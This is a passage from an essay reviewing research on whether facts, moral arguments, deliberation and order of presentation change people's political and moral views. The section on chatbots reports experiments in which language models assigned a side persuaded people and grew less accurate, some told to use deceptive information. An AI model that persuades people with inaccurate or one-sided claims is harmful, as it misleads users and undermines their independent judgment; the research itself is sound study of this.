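Researchers can avoid the problem of unmeasured traits by randomly choosing who receives facts. Curious and incurious people then end up in both groups, so any systematic difference between the groups should come from the information.

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, recruited about 4,000 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave roughly half of them interactive information about inequality. These participants typed in their household income and saw how many households earned more, as well as what they would have earned if economic growth since 1980 had benefited everyone equally. They also saw a chart showing that the economy had grown faster in periods when top tax rates were high, and a slide with the information that only the largest 0.1% of estates pay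 the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die.

| Opinion | People without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% | +12.0 points |
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74.0% | +5.0 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69.0% | +3.3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17.1% | +35.7 points |

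The information changed people's beliefs about inequality and their concern about it, but barely changed most of their views on policy. When participants chose an average tax rate for the richest 1%, the information raised their answers by less than one percentage point, while liberals' and conservatives' answers differed by about ten points.

The estate tax was a large exception, and the effect was almost the same a month later. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute it to how wrong people had been about who pays. Someone who thinks the tax will take a share of an ordinary family home has a reason to oppose it, and one fact about who pays removes that reason. The presentation also helped, since a drier version of the same information raised support by only about half.

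Kuziemko and colleagues ran further experiments with about 6,000 people to find out why greater concern about inequality had not led people to support other policies. One explanation was distrust of government. The original information had made people trust the government less, perhaps because they blamed it for letting inequality grow. When the researchers lowered trust by asking about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, support for most programmes to help the poor fell. Arousing sympathy for families at the poverty line made participants more worried about poverty but had almost no effect on the policies they favoured. Support for most of the programmes rose only when the researchers also showed what those programmes provided to such a family.

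This last result suggests that people need to know how a policy affects what they care about. A participant could learn that inequality has grown and still reasonably not know whether a higher minimum wage would reduce it. In that case, the small effects don't show that her values are unresponsive to facts, because she wasn't told how the policy would affect inequality.

Kuziemko and colleagues wanted to find out whether anything could move people's preferences, so they chose information they expected to increase support for redistribution. This makes the small effects more striking. It also means the experiment can't show what a balanced set of facts would do, because participants who saw the tax chart didn't see what an economist who opposed high taxes would have said about it. More people also dropped out of the group that received the information (20%, compared with 9%), although those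 who finished were similar in most respects to the people in the other group.

Other experiments on inequality show a similar pattern. Ciani, Fréget and Manfredi (2021) combined results from more than 80 information treatments in *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution*. On average, the information had a sizeable effect on people's perceptions of inequality and their concern about it, but only a small effect on how much redistribution they wanted.

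### Experiments with facts about immigration

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey, their average guess was 28% of the population, but the correct figure was 12%. One might expect people to worry less about immigration if they knew the real number.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years that tested whether telling people the size of the immigrant population changes their views on immigration. Some participants only read the correct figure, while others guessed it first. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Sides reports that in one of the experiments people's estimates fell by six points if they only read the figure and by 11 points if the researchers explicitly corrected them. But neither their views about the effects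 of immigration nor their preferred level of it changed consistently. The same was true when the researchers corrected guesses about the local immigrant population or the number of people in the country illegally.

Sides suggests that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then come up with a number that fits. If so, their opinion never depended on the number, and correcting it removes none of the opinion's support. A curator who looked only for mistaken beliefs to correct could easily spend much of the reflector's time on beliefs like this.

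Facts about who the immigrants are have had somewhat more effect on opinions. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) asked 1,193 Americans to estimate five statistics: the share of immigrants in the population, the share of people in the country illegally, and the shares of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. On average, participants guessed that about 24% of immigrants were unemployed. The researchers then told half of them the correct figures, including an unemployment rate of around 6%. They repeated the experiment with another sample and contacted those participants again four weeks later.

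The information improved people's attitudes towards immigrants who were already in the country legally, and the improvement lasted at least four weeks. Most of it came from Republicans and others who had started with negative views. Grigorieff and colleagues had considered that Democrats might change less because they already viewed immigrants favourably. The results fit this better than the view, held by some psychologists, that people resist facts that conflict with their politics.

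The effects on policy preferences were weaker and less general. In an earlier version of the paper, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2016) reported that the information did not change these preferences overall, although Republicans became more willing to increase legal immigration. A person may think better of her immigrant neighbours and still believe that the country has enough people.

*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, a more recent working paper, mentions only one exception to the generally muted results of such studies. *Immigration Is Difficult* tests a different kind of information, about how hard it is to immigrate legally. Most Americans, whatever their politics, know very little about the legal process, and explaining its difficulty seems more promising than disputing what sceptics already believe about the number of immigrants or their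 effects. Information about the estate tax may have worked for a similar reason. Few people have a settled opinion about how either system works, and knowing how it works bears directly on whether to change it.

Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that information generally moves people of different parties in the same direction and by similar, fairly small amounts. Two people who began 40 points apart would then finish about 40 points apart. The Republicans in Grigorieff and colleagues' study are a partial exception, since they moved towards the Democrats. But such exceptions would have to be common for full information to produce agreement.

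### Facts and discussion together

Reading five statistics for a few minutes is a poor substitute for reflection. Deliberative Polls give people several days of briefing and discussion, though the choice of briefing material can affect the result.

In September 2019, James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for *America in One Room*, a long weekend of discussion about immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of more than 800 people stayed at home but answered the same questions before and after the event. The control group matters because news that week could have changed everyone's opinions.

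Some of the shifts were much larger than those in the survey experiments. The share of the Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live and work in the country fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% afterwards. Support among Democrats for giving every child a government bond at birth fell from 62% to 21%. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply, and that they came to dislike each other less.

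The researchers contacted both groups again about a year later. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted. The researchers think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, which then affected how they followed the 2020 campaign. If so, part of the long-term effect came from what people later learned on their own.

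It is hard to say how much of the original change came from facts, because the participants also met people the policies would affect, heard arguments about fairness, and spent four days in a setting where moderators encouraged everybody to be reasonable. Some may have given milder answers because extreme ones seemed out of place. The children's bond was probably unfamiliar to most participants, so many may have had only a weak first impression to revise.

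Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate learning from discussion in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003). They followed an Australian citizens' jury asked to advise on the future of a rough road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they visited the site and heard from witnesses than during their formal discussions. This suggests that information and private thought may account for much of the change. But the study followed only one small jury, and the visit gave jurors direct experience of the rainforest as well as facts about it.

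A different objection, made by Althaus and repeated by Ahlstrom-Vij, is that being well informed also means having ways of thinking about politics and enough background knowledge to interpret new information, which people don't acquire in a weekend. If that is right, even a Deliberative Poll may be weaker evidence of what a fully informed public would think than its organisers hope. The objection would also fit Gilens's finding that specific facts had the most effect on people who already knew a lot.

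### Facts from a chatbot

Language models can give people many more facts in a short time than a survey question can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom to find out what makes these models persuasive. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

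Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. Other participants had no conversation with a model. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, given ordinary instructions, shifted ratings by roughly eight points. Conversations were about 40% to 50% more persuasive than a single short message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

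The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values and asking people about their own views before responding. Telling a model to give as many facts and as much evidence as it could worked best, and was 27% more effective than a basic instruction to persuade. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experimental conditions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference.

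However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by nearly 16 points, or 26 points if they had started out disagreeing, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

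The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use deceptive information, it was not significantly more persuasive than when they asked only for information. A model trying to produce many supporting facts may run out of good ones. Costello and colleagues also found that accurate information can be enough to persuade people, at least when debunking conspiracy theories.

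In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied conversations between voters and AI models about candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around ten points. The models relied heavily on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so.

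These effects are larger than those found in most survey experiments on policy, and they count against the idea that facts don't affect people's political opinions. One explanation is that a conversation lets a person raise their actual objection. If somebody opposes a tax because she thinks it will close her local shop, the model can address that concern, whereas a survey experiment might only give her information about inequality. This would fit Kuziemko and colleagues' finding about connecting facts to policies.

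But the researchers assigned each model a side to argue for. The same technique would have supplied facts for the opposite conclusion, and people can't easily tell whether a long list of true statements is representative. After a single conversation of this kind about eating meat, a reflector would probably move towards whichever side the model was defending. If the reflector heard both sides at equal length, they might not move much, or they might move towards the side with better facts. We can't tell which is more likely from the experiments with one-sided models.

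### From a few facts to a great many

A reflector with full information would receive far more facts than any participant in these studies, so how far the results extend to it depends largely on how the effects of separate facts combine. Suppose each fact moves a person's opinion by half a point. If a hundred facts all push in the same direction, the total shift could be 50 points. If each is equally likely to push either way, independently of the others, most of the effects cancel out and the typical net shift is only about five points. Researchers usually choose facts that push in one direction, because they want to test whether facts have any effect. A complete set would include facts that push the other way, so adding up the experimental effects would probably exaggerate how far the reflector's opinions would move.

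Facts may also change opinions only in combination. If so, the experiments understate the effect of full information, which could change opinions that no single fact has changed. Participants who learned about poverty did not change their views on most programmes until they also learned what the programmes did. Someone who distrusts the government may ignore evidence about a tax, but a reflector could also learn exactly how the government would spend the money.

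The simulations and Deliberative Polls don't settle how large these effects are. In a simulation, a "fully informed" person is someone who answers every question on a short quiz correctly, which many people can do. The method can describe a public that resembles its best-informed members, but it uses no data on anyone who knows a thousand times more. Participants in a Deliberative Poll learn a lot for a weekend. Experts on any one of the issues know far more than either group, and they still disagree about many of these policies.

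The results are probably most useful for predicting which facts would matter. Facts seem to change what people favour when the opinion depends on a mistake, as with the estate tax, and when people can see how the fact bears on what they already care about. Marta's belief that farm animals mostly live decent lives is such a mistake, so the statistics about farms would probably affect her view of intensive farming. Correcting her guess about how many people are vegetarians might have no more effect than correcting people's guesses about the number of immigrants.

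Most of the experiments measure support for policies, and a change in that support usually doesn't show whether the person's values have changed. People who came to favour a higher estate tax may have always cared about ordinary families and just learned that the tax would spare them. If this is typical, a reflector could change their mind about many policies and still have the values they started with.

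## Evidence: what moral arguments do to moral views

People usually make moral arguments to change what others think is right, not just what they expect a policy to achieve. We should therefore learn more about a reflector's values from experiments with moral arguments than from experiments with facts about taxes or immigration.

### Reasons for and against

The most discouraging results come from studies of moral dilemmas. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in a dilemma, evaluate reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then choose again. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whichever reasons they saw, participants were more likely to keep their first choice than to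 change it, and that choice predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

Stanley and colleagues attribute this partly to bias, because participants rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it. That may be right, but participants would also give these ratings if they had chosen an option because they found the reasons for it stronger. The considerations on both sides of a dilemma are also usually obvious. Someone deciding whether to sacrifice one life to save five already knows that the sacrifice would save more lives, so reading this again gives her little reason to reconsider.

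Some changes in moral judgment may have nothing to do with reasons. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a study in which people judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. People who changed their answers between the first and second occasions were more likely than others to change them again by the third. Only a small proportion of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about the case or discussed it with someone. An experiment on moral arguments therefore needs a comparison group to distinguish persuasion from changes that would have happened anyway.

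### Argument strength and time to think

A good argument ought to persuade more people than a bad one, especially if they have time to consider it. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), using a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. Some participants read a strong argument in the couple's defence: people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can cause birth defects, which aren't a risk for a couple using contraception. Others read a weak argument, that the couple was adding to the love in the world. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only if they had to wait two minutes before answering.

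This result would support the hope that a reflector can sort good arguments from bad ones, but it may not be reliable. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same main title, repeated the experiment twice with Czech students. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, cite that work as evidence that intuition, not deliberation, drives moral judgment.

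In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues gave people trick questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who answered such questions before judging moral dilemmas made more utilitarian judgments. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the study. In one, the trick questions didn't make people's judgments more utilitarian. In *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, Byrd reviews a larger literature and finds that attempts to make people more reflective have had "underwhelming effects" on their philosophical judgments. So simply telling a reflector to slow down probably won't change its moral views much.

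### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

An argument has a better chance of persuading people when they discuss it in a class. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 philosophy students at a Californian university into two groups for a week. One group read an article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and discussed it in a 50-minute class. The other group did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a film on their topic.

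All three researchers expected the students' opinions to change, but they disagreed about whether the students would eat differently. Eric Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change in what they ate. He had found earlier that philosophy professors condemn eating meat far more often than other professors do, but report eating about as much of it.

In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer taught the material to 730 students and asked for their opinions before and after. In both studies, the researchers also obtained food purchase records for the students who used campus dining cards (495 in the first study and 113 in the second).

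| Measure | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43%, compared with 29% of the charity group | 54%, up from 37% before the class |
| Share of all purchases containing meat | fell from 28% to 25% | fell from 30% to 23% |
| Share of purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat | fell from 52% to 45% | fell from 51% to 42% |

Opinions changed by 0.35 and 0.43 standard deviations, which is a lot for one article and one class. The first study didn't give students a questionnaire before the class, and the second didn't give one to students who hadn't taken the class, so each study makes up for the other's main weakness. Meat purchases stayed about the same among the charity students in the first study and among 226 students in the second who hadn't taken the classes.

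Schwitzgebel was wrong about the purchases, but his doubts had some basis. Students' opinions poorly predicted what they bought. In the follow-up, 20% of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 26% for everyone else. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut down a little on meat. In the first study, the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, and only 10% of those who used it in each group bought a vegetarian meal.

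The reduction lasted at least several weeks but may not have been permanent. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where economics students learned about meat's effects on the climate and on health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

It isn't obvious whether changes in stated views or changes in behavior matter for idealized reflection. A student who calls meat unethical and then orders a burger may be weak-willed, or she may have given the answer she thought her teachers wanted. Questionnaire answers are more useful to a theory about what the reflector would judge to be right, and purchase records to one about desires, such as Brandt's.

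The arguments the students encountered were also somewhat one-sided. The teaching assistants raised points on both sides, but no assigned reading defended eating meat. The teacher may have mattered too. In the first study, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on who led the class. Some of that range is due to chance, since there were nine small groups, and the follow-up found no clear difference between teachers. Adding a film of factory farms in the follow-up made no detectable difference to opinions.

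### Arguments for giving to charity

Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because students' opinions about it were unsettled and most philosophers who write about it favour eating less of it. Arguments on other topics may have less effect, or even the opposite of the intended effect. Students who read Singer's article on charity were less inclined to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They may have resented the challenge, or they may have understood for the first time how much Singer was asking of them, since he counts spending $200 a month in restaurants as a luxury.

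*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) tested a gentler version of Singer's argument, which did better. The 975 Americans in the analysis had a chance to win $100 and decided beforehand how much they would give to a charity for the global poor. Some first read that almost everyone would save a child drowning in front of them, that distant children matter just as much, and that evolution explains why we neglect them. Others saw a picture of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped.

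| What people saw first | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| Aisha | $45.51 |
| Aisha, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then Aisha | $47.40 |

The four appeals didn't differ significantly from one another. The argument raised donations by about six dollars, or 0.2 standard deviations, compared with seeing nothing, but the evidence is fairly weak. On the main test, the increase was significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. The argument also came with several sentences of facts about poverty and effective aid, which may account for some of the increase. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, which tests a Singer-style argument and a set of facts separately, notes that rational appeals have had mixed results in earlier studies.

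After deciding what to give, people who had read the argument felt no more morally responsible for helping poor children than people who had read nothing. Perhaps the argument got them to act on a moral view they already held, rather than changing their views.

### A whole course of arguments

Oktar and colleagues think most experiments have not tested deliberation fairly, because they last minutes or hours and use artificial cases. They followed 137 students through a semester of introductory moral philosophy at Princeton and compared them with 62 students who weren't taking the course. Both groups rated the same issues on a seven-point scale at the beginning and end of the semester. The course presented considerations for and against each position, and the instructor kept his own views private.

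Both groups' ratings moved a little, but on the 12 issues the course covered, the philosophy students' ratings moved 0.26 points further on average than the other group's, and their opinions were more likely to switch sides. The students had chosen the course themselves, so the two groups could have differed in other ways, but their initial views and their scores on measures such as open-mindedness were similar. The course ran out of time for two further issues, seat belt laws and vaccine mandates, and opinions on those didn't change.

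Views on eating meat and buying luxuries changed most, while views on abortion barely changed. The students had mostly agreed about meat and luxuries at the start, and that consensus broke down during the semester, so it is unlikely that they were just copying their classmates. It also shows that giving people the same arguments can leave them further apart.

Oktar and colleagues also asked students how much each judgment relied on intuition and on deliberation. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation grew more confident but were no more likely to change their views. Oktar and colleagues conclude that arguments work mainly by making people doubt their first reactions, as Singer tries to do with the footbridge case. The link between relying less on intuition and changing views was weak, though, and it depends on students'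 own reports of how they think. If it holds up, a curator should be especially careful with arguments that explain an intuition away, because they can lead a person to abandon a sound intuition as easily as a prejudice.

### Moral arguments from a chatbot

People may not notice when a chatbot's moral advice influences them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans short advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgments shifted towards the advice they read, although 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. They read the advice before answering, whereas the participants in Stanley and colleagues' experiments had already committed themselves. A reflector may be easier to influence before forming a view than afterwards,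 which would give some advantage to whoever supplies the first arguments.

Moral appeals may not be a chatbot's most effective method, since facts and evidence worked better in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion.

### Do people who know the arguments agree?

Professional philosophers have spent far more time on moral arguments than any student in these experiments. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 of them about a hundred philosophical questions. Large majorities agreed on some moral questions. About 82% accepted or leaned towards the view that first-trimester abortion is permissible, and about 75% thought capital punishment impermissible.

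They were much more divided about moral theory. Around 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some favoured more than one. On Marta's question, about 48% thought eating animals was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 45% thought it wasn't.

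In a survey of American professors summarized in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of ethicists thought eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and about 20% of professors in other fields. Studying the arguments may have changed the ethicists' minds, but people who already worry about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists. In the classroom experiments, students' opinions moved even though they didn't choose which topic their class would discuss, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation of the difference.

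Selection could also produce agreement that has little to do with arguments. If philosophy departments mostly attract secular liberals, we would expect a majority in favour of legal abortion or against the death penalty anyway. The disagreement about moral theory is harder to explain this way, since people from similar backgrounds should find it easier to agree. But philosophers aren't ideal reflectors, because they build careers on objecting to each other and the order in which they meet cases can affect their judgments. They may also lack a general skill at judging cases. Researchers quoted in Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* found that changes in students' judgments about thought experiments were confined to specific areas of philosophy.

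### Firm views or short lessons?

The small effects may mean that moral views are robust, and that a reflector who read every argument would end up close to where they began. Or perhaps a few minutes of reading is a poor model of long reflection, and the same person would change their views a great deal over ten years.

The case for robustness is strongest where people have already made up their minds. The clearest example is abortion, where a whole semester of argument barely affected students' views. But a single article and a class persuaded roughly one student in six or seven to call the products of factory farming unethical. Most students in California had probably heard some of the arguments before, so hearing them properly explained seems to have made a difference. This favours the second reading, at least for questions people haven't thought much about.

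However, longer exposure didn't clearly produce larger changes. The Princeton course lasted months but moved the average judgment only a quarter of a point more than taking no course did. It isn't fully comparable to the meat classes, because it covered many issues and gave students arguments on both sides, whose effects may have partly cancelled out. But a reflector with wide inputs would be in the same position, and would probably change less on most questions than someone who had read only Rachels.

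Ordinary life may also draw people back to their old habits. The Occidental students kept eating in the same dining halls with the same friends, and within a year their eating had mostly reverted. A reflector in Gloor's house by the lake wouldn't face that pressure, so a change of mind might last longer there. It is more doubtful that everyone would change their mind in the same way. The students who shared a course came to disagree more about meat, and philosophers who have had decades to consider the arguments are still almost evenly divided about it.

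## Whether the order of presentation changes the conclusion

Philosophers who have read the same arguments about eating meat still disagree, perhaps because they started with different values or because they read the arguments in different orders. If order alone can change a conclusion, a curator could steer a reflector without adding, removing or rewording anything.

### When order can matter

Order makes no difference to someone who revises their beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose Marta starts with odds of 1 to 1 that pigs can dread what is about to happen to them. The results of one experiment are three times as likely if pigs can feel dread as if they can't, so she multiplies her odds by 3. The results of another are half as likely if pigs can feel dread, so she multiplies by 1/2. Her odds end up at 3 to 2 whichever results she sees first.

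- If the favourable result comes first, her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and then to 3:2. Her confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.6.
- If the unfavourable result comes first, her odds go from 1:1 to 1:2 and then to 3:2. Her confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.33 to 0.6.

She ends at 0.6 either way because 3 × 1/2 equals 1/2 × 3. The order doesn't matter even if the two experiments aren't independent. Whichever she reads second may then count for less, but the total change still depends only on how likely the two results are together.

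Now suppose Marta also treats the question as settled once her confidence reaches 0.7, and ignores further evidence. If she sees the favourable result first, she reaches 0.75 and stays there. If she sees the unfavourable result first, she never reaches 0.7, so she takes account of both results and ends at 0.6. If she would give up pork at 0.7, whether she keeps eating it depends on the order. Gloor's conservative reflectors, who protect some of their convictions from change, follow a somewhat similar rule.

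Order can also matter for good reasons. Some material makes sense only after other material, and someone who reads a reply before the argument it answers may get little from either. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that a smile followed by a frown is different evidence about someone from a frown followed by a smile. This is a weaker reason to care about the order of presentation, because an observer who hears about the frown first can still learn that the smile came before it.

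### Earlier verdicts that constrain later ones

Moral arguments seldom include numbers, so the political philosopher Christian List used logic instead of probability. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (List, 2004) examines what happens when someone considers a series of connected statements one at a time. List's 2002 working paper of the same title describes the process in detail.

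1. The person has an initial disposition on each statement, which is the verdict they would give if they considered it alone.
2. If the statements they have already accepted imply the next one, or imply that it is false, they follow the implication and overrule their disposition.
3. Otherwise they follow their disposition.

They never go back to an earlier verdict. Suppose Marta finds each of these statements attractive when she considers it alone:

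- p: An animal's pain matters as much as equal human pain.
- If p then q: If an animal's pain matters that much, eating meat from intensive farms is wrong.
- Not-q: Eating meat from intensive farms isn't wrong.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. Marta therefore accepts the two she considers first and overrules the last.

| Statement she considers last | What she overrules | Her verdict on the meat |
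|---|---|---|
| Not-q | Her feeling that the meat is fine | Wrong |
| p | Her view of animals' pain | Not wrong |
| If p then q | The link between the pain and the meat | Not wrong |

There are six possible orders, two for each row of the table. Marta reasons correctly and has the same dispositions in all of them, so the order alone determines which statement she gives up.

List proved that different orders of presentation can lead a person to opposite verdicts on a proposition q if and only if one consistent set of statements they are disposed to accept implies q and another implies not-q. If the statements that imply q come first, the person will accept them all and then accept q, whereas they will reject q if the statements that imply not-q come first. If the person's dispositions don't conflict in this way, no consistent set of statements they are disposed to accept implies the opposite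 verdict.

A milder kind of path dependence affects people whose views are consistent but who haven't drawn all the conclusions that follow from them. Marta, for example, might accept p and "if p then q" but have no opinion about q. If q comes up last, she accepts it because it follows. If q comes up first, she passes over it and never returns to it. Her final views differ between the two cases but don't contradict each other.

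In theory, a curator's choice of order would not change the conclusion of a sufficiently rational reflector. However, people whose views already fit together need idealized reflection much less. It is meant partly to resolve conflicts like Marta's, and those are the cases in which order can determine the result.

List gives the example of a man whose conclusion depends on which issue he considers first. He thinks that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. He also thinks that national service reduces crime, and that it is justified if it does. If he starts with freedom, he rejects national service. If he starts with crime, he accepts national service and then has to deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives. Anyone who knew his dispositions could choose the order that led to the answer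 they wanted.

### Groups whose members are all consistent

A group can have the same problem even if every member's views are consistent. In another of List's examples, three members of a government vote on whether to spend more on education, health and defence. Each member wants to increase two of the three budgets, and each increase has two supporters. Nobody wants to raise taxes, but everyone agrees that increasing all three budgets would require it.

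If the voters decide on taxes first, they rule out a rise. They then approve more money for education and health but have to refuse it for defence, even though a majority supports it. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases, which commits them to a tax rise they all oppose.

List proved that the results of any voting rule will depend on order for some combination of views, if the rule treats all members equally, allows them any consistent set of views and always produces a verdict. Order also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. The member who cares most about defence could vote against the health budget, even though she supports it, to leave room for defence. This is a difficulty for proposals like Yudkowsky's, which must combine the extrapolated wishes of many people.

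However, majority voting gives the same result in every order if the members line up along a single dimension, such as from left to right, so that the supporters of any proposal all stand on one side of its opponents. Members may line up this way in some disputes about taxes. This seems less likely across all the questions a reflector would face, since someone's view of animals is a poor guide to their view of euthanasia.

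### How wording can change the order

The order in which a person thinks about a list of arguments can change even if the list stays the same. According to Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, different descriptions of the same choice can bring different considerations to mind first.

They apply the idea to an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which resembles the earlier example of the medical programme but adds a gamble. One programme will save 200 of 600 people threatened by a disease, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question gave the number of people who would be saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but when it gave the number who would die, 78% chose the gamble.

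Gold and List suggest that many people are drawn to two principles. One is that it isn't worth risking that nobody will be saved, which favours the certain programme. The other is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death, which favours the gamble. The word "saved" brings the first principle to mind, and "die" the second. People apply that principle, reach a verdict and stop, so hardly anyone notices that the two principles conflict.

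The way someone asks for a verdict can also affect it. In a study that Gold and List discuss, people considered two bets, each with an expected value of $1.40. One offered a good chance of winning $2 and the other a small chance of winning $9. Most people preferred to play the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet and on the size of the prize when they price one. A reflector might similarly give one answer when asked which of two lives is better and another when asked how much it would sacrifice for each.

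On this account, a framing effect can occur only if a person's dispositions conflict and two presentations lead them through the considerations in different orders. Gold and List leave it to psychologists to discover how often presentations do this. They also explain why people seldom notice the conflict. People can easily see that they have accepted both a statement and its negation, but finding a hidden conflict can require working out what every combination of their views implies, which takes a great deal of computation for any mind with limited capacity.

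### Trolley problems in different orders

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested professional philosophers and other people on pairs of well-known moral cases and found order effects of similar size in both groups. One would expect philosophers to be the least affected by order, because they examine conflicts among principles for a living.

One pair came from the trolley problem, the source of Singer's footbridge case. In Push, someone saves five people by pushing a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar, and in Switch, someone diverts the boxcar towards one person instead. Among philosophers who judged a case like Push first, 73% rated the two cases as equally bad or good, compared with 54% of those who judged Switch first. The order also seemed to affect the principles they endorsed afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a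 means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers who had started with a case like Push, 46% endorsed this doctrine, compared with 62% of those who had started with Switch.

In a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions under which the effect would disappear. They questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and the victim falls in front of the boxcar.

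| Pair of cases | Rated the same when Switch came first | Rated the same when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

The philosophers were no more resistant than the other participants. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long but showed the same order effect. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, considered themselves experts on it, or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

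Order mainly changed how people judged Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases. The average rating for Push hardly changed, at 5.5 and 5.2. So people who had condemned the pushing seem to have felt some pressure to condemn the switch, but people who had accepted the switch felt little pressure to accept the pushing. This differs from List's model, in which an earlier verdict can overrule any later disposition. In practice, order may matter most for judgments that people hold weakly.

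The participants also considered two disaster problems similar to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when their first problem was worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when it was worded in terms of people saved. When a second problem used the opposite wording, their answers shifted towards the answers given under the first wording, as if they were using the first problem as a standard for the second.

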